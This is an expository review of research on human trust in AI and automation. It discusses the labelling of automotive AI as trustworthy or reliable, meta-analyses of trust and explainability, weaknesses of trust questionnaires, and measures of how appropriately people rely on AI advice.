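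Companies and governments often call AI trustworthy, while some philosophers would prefer them to claim only that it is reliable. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025), Dorsch and Deroy tested whether the word used changes what people think of AI that helps them drive.

Each of the 478 participants read a definition of either reliable AI or trustworthy AI. Under both definitions, which the 2024 preprint gives in full, AI should obey the law. Reliable AI should also be effective and consistent, while trustworthy AI should do the right thing for the right ethical reasons, and should care about ethical norms or grasp moral principles. Participants then imagined using AI to plan a route, park and steer around an obstacle. The descriptions differed only in whether they called the AI trustworthy or reliable.

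People who read about trustworthy AI agreed more strongly that such technology cares about their well-being and would be easy to learn to use. The label made no significant difference to the other 11 outcomes:

- how accountable the AI was, and how much it was to blame
- people's confidence in driving with it, and in learning to drive with it
- how useful and how competent they thought it was
- whether they thought it would abuse its advantage over users, the question about integrity
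- whether they trusted it to act in their best interest
- whether they intended to use it, and how positive they felt about it
- their total score for accepting the technology

With 13 outcomes tested, the result for ease of learning could well be due to chance (p = 0.048). The result for care is stronger (p = 0.003), but the definition may have produced it. Participants had just read that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, and an attention check had asked them to pick statements that matched the definition. Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that the wording may have influenced the ratings. Even if people came to see the AI as more benevolent, they were no more inclined to use it or to trust it to act in their interest.

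The lack of any effect on blame is limited evidence, because the AI did what it was supposed to do in all three scenarios and participants had no accident to blame it for. They might judge a car more harshly after a crash if its maker had told them the car cared about doing the right thing.

Dorsch and Deroy conclude that manufacturers and policymakers would lose nothing by calling AI reliable instead of trustworthy. This seems right for people's stated intentions, although nobody in the study drove a car and no group read a description with neither label. A better argument for "reliable", added in the preprint, is that people can measure and verify whether a machine meets a standard of reliability. For example, a buyer can look up how often a car's parking system has hit something, but she has no comparable way to find out whether the system cares about her.

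## What pooled studies and questionnaires can show

Most of the experiments so far varied one or two attributes of a system and tested a few dozen or a few hundred people, and several contradict each other. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average effect, usually giving more weight to more precise studies. It also estimates how much the results differ beyond what chance would produce.

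Because studies use different rating scales, researchers first convert the results to a common unit. For experiments this is often the standardised difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people rate their trust in a reliable robot at 5 and in an unreliable one at 4, and the standard deviation is 2, the standardised difference is 0.5. For surveys the unit is usually a correlation.

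### Performance and other influences on trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled correlations from 10 papers and experimental results from 11. It separated the influence of the robot from that of the person and the environment. It divided the robot's influence into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and other attributes, such as personality, human-likeness and distance from the user. The table gives the average effects on trust, with the number of studies in brackets.

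| Influence | Standardised difference in experiments | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.71 (2) | 0.34 (5) |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.47 (8) | 0.03 (5) |
| Person | −0.02 (2) | 0.09 (7) |
| Environment, including task and team | 0.47 (5) | 0.11 (4) |

Hancock and colleagues conclude that performance had the largest influence on trust in robots. Their experimental estimate for performance comes from only two studies. Both found a sizeable effect, but the authors acknowledge that the estimate may be unstable. The five correlations for performance varied widely, and chance differences between samples explained only a few per cent of this variation. The robot's other attributes had a clear effect in eight experiments but almost none in the correlational studies, so the size of the gap between their effect and that of performance depends on the type of study.

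The figure for the person is even less reliable because it rests on two experiments, one that found no effect and one that found a strongly negative effect (−0.88). The team's follow-up, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), covered automation of all kinds and had more data, with 30 studies that compared groups and 16 that reported correlations. In the group comparisons, the average effect was 0.53 for factors related to the automation and 0.49 for factors related to the person, which had been near zero in the earlier analysis. The correlations still differed, at 0.41 for the automation and 0.16 for the person.

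In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues found that characteristics of the user, the system and the situation all predicted trust in AI. Reliability and human-likeness were both significant predictors. Some of the predictors had no bearing on how well the AI performed. The researchers suggest that designers could use these findings to raise or lower trust as needed, but making a system more human-like to raise trust would not make it more trustworthy.

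A larger synthesis, *From Tools to Agents*, pools 287 effects from more than 119,000 people. It studies acceptance of AI, which is different from trust.

None of this shows how much a system's values matter. Hancock and colleagues searched for studies by combining "robot" and "trust" with some twenty other terms, including failure rate, workload, culture and robot personality. None of the terms referred to a robot's motives or whose interests it served.

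### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218) between the explainability of AI systems and trust in them. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4 per cent of the variance in trust. Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate in some places and weak in others, but it is weak by the thresholds they quote.

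The studies' results also varied considerably, and about 78 per cent of that variation was beyond what chance would explain. If the underlying correlations follow a bell curve with the spread that Atf and Lewis report, most would lie between about zero and just under 0.4. Explainability may therefore have almost no connection with trust in some settings and a connection twice as strong as the average in others.

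Atf and Lewis say that 60 of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, while the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. They excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, so these 30 presumably reported some. But an interview doesn't produce a correlation unless someone turns the answers into numbers, and Atf and Lewis do not explain how this was done or what the numbers represented. It is therefore hard to tell what a third of the studies contributed. If a researcher coded both explainability and trust from the same interview, for instance, her overall impression of the participant could have made the two correlate.

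The paper also has smaller problems. Its text gives the correlation as 0.194 with a test statistic of 7.68, while its table gives 0.196 and 17.13. The correlations barely differ, but the test statistics are too far apart to come from the same analysis. Atf and Lewis relied on the symmetry of a plot to check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, and they report no assessment of the quality of individual studies. They also do not separate experiments that added an explanation from surveys that asked people how explainable a system seemed. In a survey, people who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand.

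### Explanations and task performance

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) analyzed 33 studies from 27 articles to find out whether explanations from explainable AI (XAI) help people make correct decisions. Each study randomly assigned people to different kinds of support and counted how many of their decisions were correct.

Among about 4,600 people, those who had an AI's advice with an explanation did better than those who had no help, with a standardised difference of 0.52 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). This difference measures the benefit of the advice and the explanation together. To isolate the explanation, Haag compared people who had both with people who had only the advice. Among about 7,700 people, the difference was 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16).

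If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would raise the average score by about six points, and an effect of 0.09 would raise it by about one. Most of the benefit of explained advice seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

Differences beyond chance made up 86 per cent of the variation between results in the first comparison and 50 per cent in the second. Much of the disagreement in the second came from five unusual results. Without them, the share fell to 15 per cent and the average effect barely changed, at 0.10. The small effect of explanations therefore isn't the result of many large benefits and many large harms cancelling out, although individual studies can still differ from it.

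Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted its result. Common concerns were that researchers hadn't described how they assigned people to groups, or had excluded participants afterwards. The rating was low for 17 studies, high for 4 and in between for 12. The riskier the studies, the more explanations seemed to help:

| Risk of bias | Added effect of explanations | 95 per cent confidence interval |
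|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Haag reports the middle effect as statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with an interval that includes zero. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Haag also counted studies as low-risk if their only fault was the lack of a published plan, so the low-risk group is less select than its name implies. A test found no sign of publication bias.

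The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, with wide margins of error for the last two. Haag suggests, but did not directly test, that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the explanation's type. This idea resembles Fok and Weld's argument about whether people can check an answer. The analysis also combined advice with and without a confidence percentage into one baseline, although Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that explanations add less when people already see a confidence figure.

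### More trust without much better decisions

A correlation of 0.196 corresponds to a standardised difference of roughly 0.4 between two groups of equal size, which is more than four times the effect Haag found on performance. The two meta-analyses drew on different sets of studies, so they don't show that the same people gained trust without improving their decisions. The results are still consistent with each other, because greater trust may lead people to accept more of an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

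An explanation can change people's decisions only where they and the AI disagree. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 questions with two options. Both are right on 56 and both are wrong on 4. Only the AI is right on 24, and only the person is right on 16. If she switches to the AI's answer on half of the 40 questions where they disagree, regardless of which answer is right, she gets 76 right. If a persuasive explanation makes her switch on three-quarters of them, she gains 6 right answers and loses 4, for a total of 78. She now switches on 30 questions instead of 20, but her score has risen by only two points.

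Some people may not switch more often. An explanation can reassure a user about answers she would have accepted anyway, which would raise her trust rating without changing her score.

### Whether reliability matters most

A 2025 tally of several hundred studies of trust in AI gives some idea of which possible causes of trust researchers have examined. They examined a system's capability, defined as performing tasks competently and reliably, 92 times. They examined human-likeness 67 times, explainability 41 times, transparency 32 times, fairness 12 times and accountability 11 times. Benevolence, integrity and value similarity are not among the twenty most common entries.

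Studying an attribute more often makes the estimate of its effect more precise, so a real effect is more likely to be statistically significant, but it does not in itself make the average effect larger. Frequency also can't explain why performance ranked first in Hancock and colleagues' experiments, since only two of them tested performance and eight tested other attributes. The tally does explain why pooled studies can't show that reliability matters more than values. An attribute that few researchers examine gets a poor estimate or none, however much people care about it.

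Reliability has another advantage because researchers often include it in their definition of trust. One commonly used questionnaire includes questions about perceived reliability and counts the answers as one of three parts of trust. If an experimenter makes an alarm less reliable and then uses this questionnaire, she is partly measuring whether people noticed the change. The reliability questions don't directly measure whether people noticed a change in the alarm's purpose.

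Even good estimates for every attribute would not be enough to rank them, because the size of an effect depends on how far the experimenter moved the attribute. Suppose that each percentage point of reliability adds 0.02 points to trust, and that trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Raising reliability from 60 to 90 per cent then produces an effect of 0.6, while raising it from 85 to 90 produces an effect of 0.1, so neither figure is the effect of reliability in general. Studies of values have the same problem, and values also lack a natural unit. One experimenter may compare a car that shares a person's view of a moral dilemma with one that takes the opposite view, while another compares agents that promote the person's first and third most important values. There is no reason to think these differences are equal to each other, let alone to any particular number of percentage points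 of reliability.

The standardised difference also depends on how much people's ratings vary. If a robot's behaviour raises trust by half a point on a five-point scale, the standardised difference is 0.71 when the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7, and 0.45 when they have a standard deviation of 1.1. An attribute can therefore appear to have a larger effect in a sample of similar students than in a sample of the general public, even though trust rose by the same amount in both. The difference between 0.71 and 0.45 is slightly larger than the gap between performance and other attributes in Hancock and colleagues' experiments.

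A fairer comparison would vary both the adviser's reliability and its values for the same people, and measure how much of one they would give up for the other. If people trusted a like-minded adviser that was right 80 per cent of the time as much as an opposed one that was right 88 per cent of the time, the difference in values would offset eight percentage points of reliability. That result would apply only to those values and that task, and people might refuse any such trade-off when the stakes were high.

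### Two scales that barely agree

A meta-analysis treats different questionnaires as measures of the same thing. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds for two widely used trust scales. They reanalysed answers from 129 students who had used an imperfect alarm system in four simple flight-simulation experiments.

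Jian and colleagues developed the first scale in 2000 by asking people which words they associated with trust and distrust. This 12-item scale was the most common choice in the tally of research on AI. Chancey and colleagues adapted the second scale in 2017 from an older questionnaire to fit Lee and See's three grounds of performance, process and purpose.

Each scale was internally consistent, but students' scores on one were only weakly related to their scores on the other. The mismatch came mainly from the distrust items in the first scale, which did not predict any of the three parts of the second. The trust items predicted all three, though not strongly. Yamani and colleagues conclude that distrust is more than low trust, so a person can trust and distrust a system at the same time. For example, someone might rely on an alarm to catch most faults and still be wary of it.

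Another possible explanation is that people answer negatively worded questions differently from positively worded ones, whatever the subject. In either case, many researchers reverse the distrust scores and add them to the trust scores, which makes the total hard to interpret.

The choice of scale can change an experiment's result. In one of the four experiments, the first scale showed that students doing three tasks at once trusted the alarm more than those doing two, but the second scale showed no difference. In another, a heavier workload lowered trust on the second scale but had no effect on the first.

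The second scale's measure of purpose also has a weakness for studying values. Chancey and colleagues took it from questions about faith, meaning confidence in a system regardless of its past behaviour, rather than a judgement about why someone built the system. A driver may have complete faith that her navigation device will find a route in a strange city without ever wondering whether shops paid to have the route pass them.

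### Benevolence and integrity in a questionnaire

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) found that people hardly distinguished benevolence from integrity when they rated an AI. Their 403 American participants read a short introduction to a new chatbot and answered 11 questions based on Mayer and colleagues' theory. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between benevolence and integrity was 0.966. Each had more in common with the other than with the questions meant to measure it, so Liu and colleagues merged the two into "human-like trust". They kept competence separate, as "functionality trust".

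A correlation that high makes it almost impossible to tell which of the two influences anything else. Separating their effects would take about 15 times as many people as it would if they were unrelated, so a sample of 403 does this only as well as a sample of about 27 would if they were unrelated. If a survey of ordinary size finds that an AI's benevolence increases people's trust but its integrity does not, the difference may well be due to chance.

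The participants may have merged benevolence and integrity because they knew so little about the chatbot. They had not yet used it, and the introduction covered only its name, country of origin, uses and how advanced it was. The students in Kox and colleagues' experiment knew more about their guide. After it said it had chosen the faster route past explosives, they rated its benevolence lower but its integrity about the same. People may be able to distinguish the two in a machine once it does something more relevant to one than the other.

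Liu and colleagues did find a difference using the broader distinction between competence and human-like trust. They told half of the participants that an American company had made the chatbot, and the other half that a Chinese company had. Human-like trust was lower for the supposedly Chinese chatbot, by a standardised difference of 0.26, while functionality trust was the same for both. Participants apparently doubted the intentions behind the chatbot but not its skill.

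All participants then debated with the same model, GPT-4o, which argued against their initial view on government surveillance or social media. The average participant moved about ten points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference to the size of this shift. A researcher who had measured only trust would have expected the Chinese label to reduce the chatbot's influence.

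In studies of system values, a rating of benevolence or integrity may therefore reflect a general impression of good character. Researchers can report that people saw a robot as less moral after it kept its coins, but they need stronger evidence to say which moral quality people thought it lacked. Neither rating measures value similarity, because a user may think that an AI cares about her welfare and has firm principles, and still disagree with it about what matters. To study similarity, researchers have to ask about it directly and check whether people perceive the values that the designers intended, since participants in the hostage-rescue study did not.

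### Counting changes of mind

Hancock and colleagues noted in 2011 that research on trust in robots relied almost entirely on asking people about their trust once, after they had interacted with the robot. They recommended also measuring behaviour. The tally of AI research suggests that measuring behaviour is still unusual. Researchers examined intention to use a system as a consequence of trust 144 times, actual use 13 times, and following a recommendation 8 times.

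The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis review are exceptions, because all of them measured whether people relied on the AI appropriately. The older way to measure this is to compare a person's final answers with the AI's advice, but people may give the same answer as the AI without having relied on it. In the example of the 100 questions, the person who switched on half of the disagreements gave the AI's answer on 68 of the 80 questions it got right, but she had already chosen 56 of those answers herself.

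In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures that avoid this by recording the person's answer before and after she sees the advice. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which she switched her answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which she kept her answer when she was right at first and the AI was wrong. Ten of the 22 experiments use this approach.

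| Response to the 40 disagreements | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches on half, regardless of who is right | 50% | 50% | 76 |
| Switches on three-quarters, regardless of who is right | 75% | 25% | 78 |
| Switches on three-quarters when the AI is right and a quarter when it is wrong | 75% | 75% | 86 |

If someone switches to the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, the percentage of correct advice she accepts and the percentage of wrong advice she rejects add up to 100. If an explanation raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount, she has become more willing to defer to the AI but no better at judging it. She is telling good advice from bad only if the total exceeds 100 per cent.

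One drawback of these measures is that asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice changes how they behave. Buçinca and colleagues used the same procedure as a form of cognitive forcing, to stop people from accepting advice without thinking. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this kind of procedure. People who ask a chatbot a question usually see its answer before they have formed their own, so these experiments may underestimate how often chatbot users follow bad advice. The participants were also mostly novices or online workers with little at stake, and seven experiments used a simulated AI.

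Behavioural measures could nevertheless settle some questions about values that ratings can't. Raees and Papangelis warn that people can express high trust in a system that aligns with them without any sign of relying on it appropriately. To test this, an experimenter could have two AI advisers give the same mixture of right and wrong factual answers, and tell users that one shares their priorities and the other does not. If users switched to the like-minded adviser's answers more often than to the other's, by the same margin whether the answers were right or wrong, shared values would be increasing their reliance without improving their judgement. This test would work for questions such as how many people die in diving accidents, but not for the parent's choice about a promotion, which has no right answer.
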